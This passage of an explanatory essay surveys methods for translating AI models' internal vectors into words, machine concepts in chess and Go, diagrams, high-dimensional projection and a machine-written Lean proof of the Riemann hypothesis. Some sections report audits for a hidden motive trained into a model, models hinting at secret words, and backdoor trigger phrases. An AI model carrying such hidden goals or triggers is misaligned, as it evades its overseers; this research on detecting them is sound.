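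The FVE score weights each part of a vector by how much it varies, but a part that varies little may still decide the answer. The researchers' results also show that the score is a poor guide to description quality across models. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information the vector should hold. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

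A translation that scores 0.7 loses information, whatever the score measures. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token description can carry at most about 8,300 bits. That is far below the vector's nominal capacity, so the description could not specify every possible vector exactly. It might still preserve everything that matters to the model's next step.

### Editing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its vector at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

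The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor, subtracted one vector from the other, and added the difference to the model's own vector at the line break. When they added enough of it, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". One such line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

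The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the model's vector with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme did not change. So the text had identified a direction that affects the rhyme, but the rebuilt vector was not an adequate substitute for the real one. The replacement did work on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the failure may be partly because the researchers chose the wrong layer.

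Adding anything derived from the word "mouse" might make a model write "mouse", but a second experiment is harder to explain this way. A user asked for an odd number, while the model's background instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and left the odd and even numbers alone, the model gave odd numbers much more often. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

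The reconstructor relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the verbalizer's words, rather than on a private code the two might have developed, such as one that used the order of paragraphs to carry information. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French all lowered the FVE only slightly.

The descriptions have also been useful in practice. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions showed it treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test, in which an automated auditor had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the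 training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% with other tools.

### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the text never mentions. For the carrot couplet, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were right more often than statements about particular names or quotations, and that those that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Anyone can catch an invented quotation by looking at the prompt, but a claim about what the model was planning can't be checked that way.

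Rebuilding the vector exposes false details only weakly, even though they should not help the reconstructor. Deleting a true statement from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably in individual cases. False statements related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones, since the wrong king from the right dynasty still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, objects more generally that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough to regenerate the vector, not that its individual claims are true.

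Researchers disagree about whether more training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) applied the standard training to three families of open models and found that unsupported details increased, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour.

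Chen attributes part of the problem to the scoring, which is based on the reconstructor's single best guess. Suppose one description narrows a number in the vector down to either −1 or 1, with equal chances, while another implies only a bell-shaped distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In both cases the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the verbalizer gets the same reward, even though the first description is much more informative. Chen's method, Flow-NLA, scores a description by the whole range of vectors that fit it. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details but did not eliminate them.

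Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, take a different route. One program tries to reconstruct the original text from a vector, and another program answers questions using only that reconstruction. They then train the first program by showing it pairs of its own attempts and which of the two preserved more. One of their tests used 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' medical notes, each reduced to a single vector:

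| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Correct sex | Correct main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier methods | 1–9% | 87–99% | 99–100% | 46–52% |
| Zhao and colleagues, before training on pairs | 0% | 6% | 96% | 38% |
| Zhao and colleagues, after training on pairs | 3% | 10% | 70% | 51% |
| Answering without any information | 0% | 0% | 70% | 11% |

The new method invents far fewer names, mainly because it leaves names out, and it almost never recovers the right one. After training on pairs, it also did no better at reporting the patient's sex than a program given no information, although the vector contained the patient's sex and the other methods could recover it. Zhao and colleagues had rewarded their program for preserving the gist and for proper nouns and numbers, and these rewards seldom depended on anyone's sex. As rate-distortion theory would suggest, a lossy translation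 keeps what its makers reward, and a reader would not know that anything was missing.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

The medical test measures only whether a vector preserves the input text, which anyone can already read. A translation of the vector is interesting if it conveys what the model has added, such as a plan, a suspicion or a fact missing from the text.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, doubt that some popular methods for describing a model's internal vectors in words reveal information about the model itself. They tested two predecessors of natural language autoencoders, Patchscopes and LIT, on models with eight billion weights. Earlier studies had used questions such as which currency belongs to the country in a text. LIT, which reads the vectors, answered 64% of these questions correctly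 for one model and 61% for another. The same models scored 64% and 68% when they read the text without the vectors. So a good score on these questions does not show that LIT had learned anything about the target model.

Li and colleagues then invented people with made-up countries, foods and drinks, and trained the target model on their biographies. The model that wrote the descriptions had never seen these facts, so it could get them only from the target's vectors. Both methods scored zero accuracy on every category of question. In another version, the invented people had real countries and foods, shuffled so that they did not match what a name would suggest. Here the describing model's answers matched the stereotype more often than they matched what the target had learned.

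The most worrying result came when the researchers reversed the arrangement and taught the fictional facts to the describing model but not to the target. The describing model then gave the "right" answer between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the category and method. A person reading those answers would have wrongly concluded that the target knew the facts.

These experiments did not include natural language autoencoders, in which the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. The verbalizer therefore starts with the same knowledge as the target, but this makes it harder to tell which model's knowledge a description contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could draw conclusions that are not in the vector. They also found that it sometimes quotes the input word for word, although its 500-token limit prevents it from copying longer texts in full.

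The best answer to the objection comes from an experiment in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which used copies of a model that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The researchers gave three copies the same text and applied the original model's verbalizer without retraining it, and it produced three different answers. Since the text and the verbalizer were the same each time, the difference must have come from the vectors.

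### Translating the difference between two models

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, translate only the difference between two models. They give the same text to an original model and a retrained copy, subtract one model's vector from the other's, and pass the result to the verbalizer. The verbalizer was not trained on such differences, so the researchers first checked whether its translations follow vector arithmetic. In the well-known example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give roughly "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations, the descriptions named the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time when the vectors came from the words themselves. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

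For most of the copies with a secret word, at least one description of the difference contained that word. The clearest signals came from tokens before the user's question, where the text contains no clue. Some apparent successes were false. "Book" appeared in the descriptions for nearly every copy, so finding it in those for the copy whose secret was "book" proved little. Individual descriptions were also unreliable. After further training on other secret words, the share of descriptions that named an unfamiliar secret rose from 9% to 36% for one model but only from 6% to 10% for another.

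A secret word is an easy target because it is already a word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried to identify what kind of harmful advice some models had learned to give, such as reckless financial tips. An automated investigator using the verbalizer's descriptions scored an average of 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. The best alternative, which combines several simpler tools, scored 3.55, and an investigator that could only chat with the models scored 1.80. The verbalizer tended to open with the genre of the text, as in "Blog-style article tone", and such labels obscured the dangerous part. One copy's makers had retrained it so heavily on computer code that the original verbalizer was useless for it.

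All this suggests that a good part of what a vector contains can be put into English, especially its theme and the model's immediate plans. The descriptions convey much less about how a model reaches a result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their method describes what a vector holds at one point, but not how the model combines information across layers or which algorithm it follows. For the couplet, the description gives the plan to rhyme with "rabbit" but not how the model found the rhyme. The researchers also think a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model trained to produce a particular behaviour in response to a hidden trigger phrase may be unable to name the phrase, even when other tools can detect it.

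### When there is no word for it

A translation also depends on the vocabulary available. Suppose a model has to name the edge of the region from which light cannot escape an object's gravity. To answer "event horizon", it has to connect the description to the idea of a black hole. Some tools turn a vector into a ranked list of single tokens, and here they return "black", which could also begin "black coffee". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses these tokens as clues. The model generates phrases that begin with them, and a separate calculation scores how well each phrase matches the original vector.

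In 2,400 test sentences, the right phrase ranked in the top ten an average of 37% or 55% of the time, depending on which tool supplied the clues. When the researchers added the right phrase to the list of candidates, it ranked in the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases. So the scoring usually worked, and the main difficulty was coming up with the phrase. But all these phrases already existed in English. If a model held a concept that people had never named, no list of candidates could include the right phrase for it.

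*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for such concepts. People already do this when an idea is useful but takes too long to spell out each time, as with "doomscrolling". The paper argues that when researchers find something in a model that resembles a human concept, they have found a machine concept that partly overlaps with it, and using the human word hides the difference. People could also combine a new word with existing ones, to ask for "more" of the concept or ask when it applies.

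In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add one new word to a model's vocabulary. They train the list of numbers that represents the word on examples of a concept and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Users can then put the word in a request to get, for instance, flattery, a shorter text or a wrong answer. The model can also describe what the word means to it. For a word trained on wrong answers, the description included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

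To check such a description, the researchers substitute it for the new word in the model's input and see whether the model behaves the same way. Hewitt and colleagues found that some of the synonyms a model gave for a new word looked unrelated to human readers but had the intended effect on the model. They call these machine-only synonyms. A definition can therefore pass the test, and be a faithful translation for the model, without helping a person understand the word.

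These experiments mostly transfer concepts from people to machines, because the researchers began with concepts they already had, such as flattery and length. If people were given a word for a concept that only the machine has, they could repeat it without knowing when to apply it. People learned "doomscrolling" easily because they had already done it, but they would need examples to learn an unfamiliar concept.

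### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because programs play it better than people and chess players have a rich vocabulary for it. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The drop could mean that the deeper layers contain chess concepts unknown to people, but it could also mean that those layers are used to choose a move rather than to represent the position.

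In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts that people didn't know and teach them. They used DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's activation vectors, so a position contains more of the concept the further its vector extends in that direction.

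To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many continuations. Schut and colleagues compared its internal states along the continuation it preferred with its states along inferior ones. They looked for a direction that consistently scored the preferred continuation higher and used as few of the vector's numbers as possible. If the state were (5, 2, 7) on the preferred continuation and (5, 2, 3) on an inferior one, a direction that uses only the third number would separate them. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares finding a meaningful new concept among all possible directions to finding a needle in a haystack. Schut and colleagues search for the direction by convex optimisation, in which any solution that is best locally is also best overall.

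This produces many directions, most of them of no use to a chess player. The researchers applied two filters:

- **Teachability:** They collected positions in which a concept was especially strong and used AlphaZero's choices in them to train an earlier, weaker version of the program. They kept the concept if the weaker version then chose more of AlphaZero's moves in new positions involving the same concept.
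- **Novelty:** They worked out the main directions in AlphaZero's internal states for its own games and, separately, for games between people. They kept the concept if the directions from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately.

In the human part of the study, four top grandmasters first looked for the best move in a set of example positions. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and continuations for those positions, and finally tried new positions involving the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often on the new positions than on the first set.

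This is direct evidence that people can sometimes learn what a superhuman program has found for itself, but it comes from only four people. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group that practised on AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The players may have learned the particular concepts, or just got used to the kind of move AlphaZero usually plays, which counted as the right answer throughout.

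The teachability filter also limits the conclusion. Before any grandmaster saw the concepts, the researchers discarded those that a weaker copy of AlphaZero could not learn. If some machine concepts are beyond human reach, they would probably be among those discarded. Some concepts that the copy did learn might also have been too hard for people, since the copy has the same kind of network as its teacher and a person does not. The study shows that people can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts, but it leaves open how many they cannot learn.

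The lesson consisted of positions and moves, with no name or definition for the concept behind them. The score depended on which moves the players chose, not on whether they could say what they had learned. A grandmaster could improve without being able to state the idea, much as Polanyi's cyclists stay upright without being able to explain how. Still, every position and move in the lesson can be written in ordinary chess notation, so a text containing only examples was enough to pass something on, even though nobody had put the concept itself into a sentence.

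### What Go players learned

A much larger and less controlled experiment began in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unlike human play that commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Professional players soon had access to programs of similar strength. For any position, these programs show an estimate of each side's chance of winning and the predicted continuations, but no explanation in words.

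*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 with the moves a strong program would have made. The quality of human decisions improved markedly after programs became stronger than people. Players also made more moves that no one had played before in the same situation, and these new moves were more often good. This suggests that players were doing more than memorising the program's choices, though they may have copied some of the new moves directly from a program.

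Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also found that professionals' moves improved after such programs became publicly available. The gains were greatest early in the game, and younger players gained more than older ones. Memory helps most in the opening, because the same positions recur from game to game. In the middle of a game, almost every position is new, so a player needs to understand why a move is good. The smaller improvement there is consistent with players copying a program's moves more easily than they learned its judgment, but there may also have been less room for improvement in those positions.

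In some cases, players did find the reasons. Go teachers used to warn against invading a corner at the 3-3 point early in the game, because the invader gained a small territory but gave the opponent a strong wall facing the rest of the board. AlphaGo and its successors often invaded there early. They left out a pair of moves at the end of the traditional sequence, which left the opponent's wall with more weaknesses. Once players noticed this, a coach could explain it in a sentence or two. The program had supplied the move, but people had to work out the explanation from many examples. A good move need not have such an explanation, and a player who copies one without knowing a reason for it may not notice when a small change in the position makes it bad.

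### Which tacit knowledge can become explicit?

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, offers a way to distinguish the reasons something might go unsaid in such cases. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he argues that Polanyi's readers have lumped together several things that people leave unsaid for different reasons.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of how people happen to deal with one another. They keep secrets, misjudge what a listener needs to hear, or don't realise that a detail matters. In the 1970s, Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone, and those that did succeed had contact with someone who had already built one. For example, certain electrical leads had to be short. The people with working lasers had made them short without knowing that it mattered, so they had not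 thought to mention it. Once somebody noticed, it was easy to write down. The omitted moves at the 3-3 point are similar.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the limits of human bodies and brains. Polanyi gave a formula for balancing on a bicycle, in which the rider turns the handlebars to suit the angle of the fall and the speed. Nobody can ride by calculating it because, as Collins points out, bicycles fall over too quickly. A rider could follow the formula if they fell slowly enough, as they would in very weak gravity, and a machine can follow it in ordinary gravity. Collins therefore thinks that science can make this kind of knowledge explicit, even though people cannot use the result the way they use their own skill.

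Collective tacit knowledge is the kind that Collins thinks nobody knows how to make explicit. It includes knowing how far to stand from a stranger and how to cycle in a particular city's traffic, which requires judging what drivers there expect. The right behaviour differs between societies, and people learn it by living in them.

Under Collins's categories, AlphaZero's skill at chess cannot be collective, because the program learned from the rules and its own games and never took part in any society. The skill is already explicit in the sense that every number in the network is stored and another computer can use it. But a grandmaster cannot carry out the network's calculation, just as a cyclist cannot work through the formula for balancing a bicycle while riding. A useful concept, such as an undefended king, would be a shortcut that makes part of the calculation simple enough for a human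 brain. The obstacle, on this account, is the player's limited capacity rather than language, though the categories do not guarantee that such a shortcut exists.

Language models learned from text written by people, so some of what they can do, such as judging whether a remark is rude, depends on the social knowledge that Collins considers hardest to spell out. In those cases a person may understand a model's output without translation, because they grew up with the same unwritten rules.

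## Can pictures show what sentences cannot?

The four grandmasters studied positions that anyone could write out as lists, such as "white king on g1, white rook on e1". Each list would include every piece, but a player reading it would struggle to notice an open file (a column of empty squares leading towards the opponent), which a good player sees at once on a board.

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader could reconstruct each from the other. They are also computationally equivalent if any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is quick and easy to draw from the other. The list and the board are only informationally equivalent.

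Larkin and Simon compared a list with a drawing on a physics problem that asks how heavy one weight must be to balance another when they hang from ropes and three pulleys. A program can solve it in seven steps, using rules such as "a rope pulls equally hard on both sides of a pulley". If the facts are in a list, the program must search it repeatedly. To confirm that the first weight hangs from only one rope, for example, it checks all 25 entries, and the seven steps take 138 checks in total. If the facts are instead filed by their place in a drawing, the program finds what it needs at the current spot or the next one, with almost no searching. Both methods give the same answer, that the second weight must be five times as heavy as the first.

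These are counts of a program's steps, based on the assumption that looking at one spot in a drawing reveals everything there without further computation. Larkin and Simon add that a diagram helps only people who know how to use it. A beginner looking at the chessboard sees the empty squares but doesn't notice that they form an open file.

### Conclusions that come free

Drawing a few facts often puts other facts on the page as well. Atsushi Shimojima, who studies diagrams at Doshisha University in Japan, calls these free rides, because a reader can see them without deducing them. Blake, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Free Rides and Observational Advantages in Set Visualizations*, give an example about a group of travellers:

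- Everyone who went to Denmark also went to Germany.
- Nobody went to both Germany and Mali.
- Everyone who went to Oman also went to Denmark.
- Everyone who went to Uganda also went to Denmark.
- Nobody went to both Uganda and Oman.

A linear diagram shows the same facts with one line per country. Where two lines cover the same stretch of the page, the same people went to both countries:

```
Germany  ━━━━━━━━━━━━━━━━━━
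Denmark  ━━━━━━━━━━━━━━
Oman     ━━━━━
Uganda          ━━━━━
Mali                         ━━━━━
```

To find out whether anyone went to both Mali and Uganda, a reader of the sentences has to work out that everyone who went to Uganda also went to Denmark, and therefore to Germany, and that nobody who went to Germany went to Mali. A reader of the drawing can see that nobody went to both, because the lines for Mali and Uganda don't overlap. The five countries form ten pairs. The sentences cover five of those pairs and the drawing shows all ten, although it contains no extra information. The reader does need to know that the lengths of the lines mean nothing.

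Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima explain in *What Makes an Effective Representation of Information* that a sentence usually has one relationship that carries meaning, while a drawing like this has one for every pair of lines. This difference doesn't hold for all pictures, because some logical diagrams also make only one statement each.

To test whether people benefit from free rides, Blake and colleagues gave 404 people 20 multiple-choice questions based on sets of statements like the one above. Some people saw only the text, and others also saw a diagram. In a second study, 417 people saw either the text or a diagram. In an Euler diagram, each country is a circle placed inside another circle or apart from it, depending on the facts. A Venn diagram always has the same overlapping ellipses, and the regions that contain nobody are shaded.

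| What people saw | Correct when the diagram came with the text | Correct when the diagram replaced the text |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 51% | 52% |
| Venn diagram | 51% | 60% |
| Linear diagram | 88% | 89% |
| Euler diagram | 91% | 91% |

In the first study, people with linear or Euler diagrams were also faster, taking about 30 seconds per question instead of 48. The right answer was always a free ride, meaning that people could read it directly off the diagram, so the results show how much a drawing helps when it suits the question. Halford's participants had bar graphs but were still guessing when five variables interacted.

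The Venn diagrams offered the same free rides as the other two kinds, but people made little use of them. Many people in the Venn group also gave up before the end of the first study, so the true accuracy may be even lower. Because the five ellipses can represent any combination of five groups, they cut one another into many small regions, and the reader has to work out which ones together make up "Uganda but not Germany". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar trade-off in the history of logical diagrams, between how much a system can express and how visually clear it is.

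### Fitting thousands of dimensions onto a page

A point in a flat picture can show two numbers by its position and perhaps three more by its colour, size and movement. An activation vector has thousands of numbers, so a program that draws such vectors has to project them, which means replacing each long list of numbers with a much shorter one.

Projection onto a page must distort some distances. At most three points on a sheet of paper can all be the same distance apart, but in 99 dimensions a hundred points can. In any flat drawing of those hundred points, the longest distance is at least nine times the shortest, because a hundred points separated by a minimum distance must spread over a wide area.

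Mapping points into a few hundred dimensions preserves distances much better. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem from 1984, shows that n points can be mapped into about 8 ln n / ε² dimensions while every distance between them stays within a fraction ε of its true value. For 10,000 points and an error of 20%, this is 8 × 9.21 / 0.04, or about 1,842 dimensions. The formula doesn't include the original number of dimensions, so the result is the same whether the points start with 20,000 dimensions or 20 million.

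The standard method is simple. Each new coordinate is a random weighted sum of the old ones. A single sum gives a poor estimate of how far apart two points are, but many sums together give a good one. With 10,000 points, there are about 50 million distances to preserve:

| Dimensions after projection | Distances within 20% of the true value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 99.5% |
| 500 | All 50 million, in most attempts |

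About 500 dimensions are enough for 10,000 points, although Chari and Pachter (2023) write in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that at least 1,842 are required. The formula gives a sufficient number of dimensions, not the minimum.

Still, no method can reduce hundreds of dimensions to two for every set of points and approximately preserve the distances between them. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved that for most values of the allowed error ε, some sets of n points need a number of dimensions proportional to ln n / ε², whatever method is used. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, completed the proof of a slightly smaller formula that holds for all values of ε, with ln(2 + ε²n) in place of ln n. For 10,000 points and a 20% error, this lowers the logarithm from 9.2 to 6.0.

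The key construction in Jain's proof came from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The construction repeatedly halves the number of dimensions while keeping the total error below the limit. Jain explains the idea in under two pages, so people can follow at least this piece of machine mathematics in ordinary mathematical language.

These limits apply to the worst case. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) point out that real data often vary in far fewer ways than they have dimensions. For example, a rolled-up sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but two numbers can locate any point on it.

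### Maps of cells

Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, which makes every cell a point in thousands of dimensions. They usually draw these points with one of two programs, t-SNE and UMAP, which sacrifice most distances and try to keep neighbours together. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* outlines the method for UMAP, and t-SNE works in a similar way:

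1. The program finds each cell's nearest neighbours in the full data and gives closer pairs a higher weight. Biologists often reduce the data to about 50 dimensions first.
2. It places all the cells on a page and calculates similar weights from their positions there.
3. It moves the cells little by little to make the two sets of weights match. This pulls neighbours together and pushes other cells apart.

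The result usually looks like a group of coloured islands, one for each type of cell. To measure how well such maps match the full data, Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the full data. They used a score that is 0 if the two lists are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. The maps were also poor at showing which types of cell were most alike. For groups of cells that were all about equally far apart in the full data, the ratio of the longest distance to the shortest was 4 to 200 times as large on the maps.

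Such distortions can lead to wrong conclusions. Chari and Pachter used two methods to merge pancreas cell data collected with different laboratory techniques. Both methods mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, but on the UMAP maps one appeared to have worked and the other to have failed. In other tests, whole groups of cells appeared or disappeared when the researchers changed the number of neighbours the program considered. UMAP also broke a rolled-up sheet into separate pieces, even though the sheet can be mapped flat.

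To show how arbitrary t-SNE and UMAP maps are, Chari and Pachter wrote a program that arranges cells in the shape of an elephant. By their two measures, the elephant was about as faithful to the data as the maps were.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that both measures test how well a map preserves distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to do. They tested whether a cell's type could be predicted from its ten nearest neighbours on the map. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time on the t-SNE and UMAP maps, and less than 62% of the time on the elephant. The types came from earlier analyses of the same data, which could have favoured the maps, but simulated cells with known types led to the same conclusion. On every map, however, less than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours were also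 its nearest neighbours in the full data.

A t-SNE or UMAP map therefore shows fairly well what type a cell is, but poorly which cells are most like it or how different two types are. Both sides accept that the maps distort distances and that researchers should check anything they notice in a map against the full data. They disagree about whether looking at the map first does more good than harm. Chari and Pachter think it encourages people to see what they expect. They also warn that common software uses the same list of neighbours to sort cells into types and to draw the map, so a map that agrees with the types is not independent evidence for those types.

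de Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak and one of UMAP's inventors, compare the maps to microscopes. Maps of this kind have helped them notice clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, as well as mislabelled and duplicated samples. They also suggest why the maps attract more criticism than simply sorting data into groups, which arguably distorts it more. People tend to believe what they see, and a misleading picture is hard to forget.

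### Sliders and slices

Some newer tools show users where a map is unreliable. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (2024) describes a tool that flags cells whose position on the map is doubtful. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) describes software that lets users explore how a map stretches or shrinks distances in different places. These tools show some of what the simplification has changed, which explanations of neural networks usually don't.

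Another approach is to show an exact slice of a model instead of a distorted view of the whole. Suppose a model has ten inputs. A square of coloured cells shows how the output depends on two of them, and the user sets the other eight with sliders that have 20 positions each. Those eight sliders have 20⁸ combinations, or 25.6 billion, and each combination produces a different slice. Looking at every slice for one pair of inputs, at one second each, would take about 800 years, and there are 45 pairs.

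The number of squares a user needs to see depends on the model. If the inputs contribute separately, moving a slider makes the whole square lighter or darker without changing its pattern, and a user can see this after a few moves. The stairwell lamp with twenty switches is almost as easy if it follows the odd-number rule. A square for two of its switches has four cells, and flipping any other switch swaps the lit and unlit ones. A user who noticed that this always happens could guess the rule. But if the electrician had reversed the lamp for one random setting of the twenty switches, the exception would appear in only one of the 262,144 squares for those two switches, and the user would probably never find it.

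A program can search the slices far faster than a person, but someone has to tell it what to look for. People who view one slice at a time have to remember earlier slices to compare them with the current one. Showing several side by side avoids this, although only a few fit on a screen.

In experiments by Blake and colleagues, people who had all the information in front of them in Venn diagrams still did no better than with text. The diagrams didn't move, so the experiments don't show whether sliders improve understanding.

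### A picture of the whole table

A picture can make a conclusion much easier to find, but it does not reduce the amount of information that has to be shown. The lamp with twenty switches has 1,048,576 settings, the number of dots in a square image 1,024 dots wide. Each row can stand for one setting of the first ten switches and each column for one setting of the other ten, with a white dot wherever the lamp is on. If coin tosses decided which settings turn the lamp on, this image would replace a description of about 175,000 words and fit on an ordinary computer screen, but it would still contain about a million bits, and a viewer would see only grey static. A lamp with thirty switches would need 1,024 such images, and one with forty would need more than a million.

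If the lamp follows the odd-number rule, the image is a dense, regular pattern. Sorting the rows and columns so that those with an odd number of switches up come first would turn the image into four large squares, two black and two white, and make the rule easy to see. But to choose that order, a person would already have to suspect that odd and even mattered. For the coin-toss lamp, almost certainly no order of rows and columns would produce such a simple picture.

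## What happened when people tried to read the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

In November 2026, mathematicians received a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was far too long for anyone to read. The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers s for which that sum has no finite total. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that this function equals zero only when s is −2, −4, −6 and so on, or when the real part of s is ½.

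Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859, and it matters because the zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The statement is easy to convey. Its definition in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, is two lines long. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) presents it as an animation in which a point climbs a vertical line of inputs while its output loops around and repeatedly passes through zero.

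### Seventeen million lines and no paper

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model Claude. The proof also covers the same claim for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that only one of the files contained comments.

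Alpöge wrote in his note that a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long. Three days later he admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. The communities had confirmed that the Lean statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers find no error in it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another took just over three minutes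 on 64. A person who spent ten seconds on each line, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 24 years.

Within a day, programs had therefore given mathematicians justification for believing the theorem, although some philosophers dispute whether a proof that nobody has read counts as a proof. Mathematicians had gained hardly any understanding from it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett 2026).

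### Maps of the code

Some readers began by mapping the files. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* is a web page that draws each module as a rectangle, larger for longer modules, and lets the user click on one to read its code. Its maker used a program to guess each module's field of mathematics, but the guesses matched a language model's reading only about half the time. The map gives a good idea of how much code there is and which modules rely on which, but what the code is about is much less certain.

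Jay reports that volunteers analyzed the proof and found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools that the argument needs, including established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. A mathematician writing a paper would cite those theories in a line or two.

Earlier in 2026, Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic, the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, had already proved the theorem in 1995 in about 130 journal pages, building on a large body of earlier work. Millions of lines of machine-written Lean can therefore correspond to an argument that specialists read and understand, so the length of Alpöge's files was not good evidence that his proof had no readable form.

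### The argument in outline

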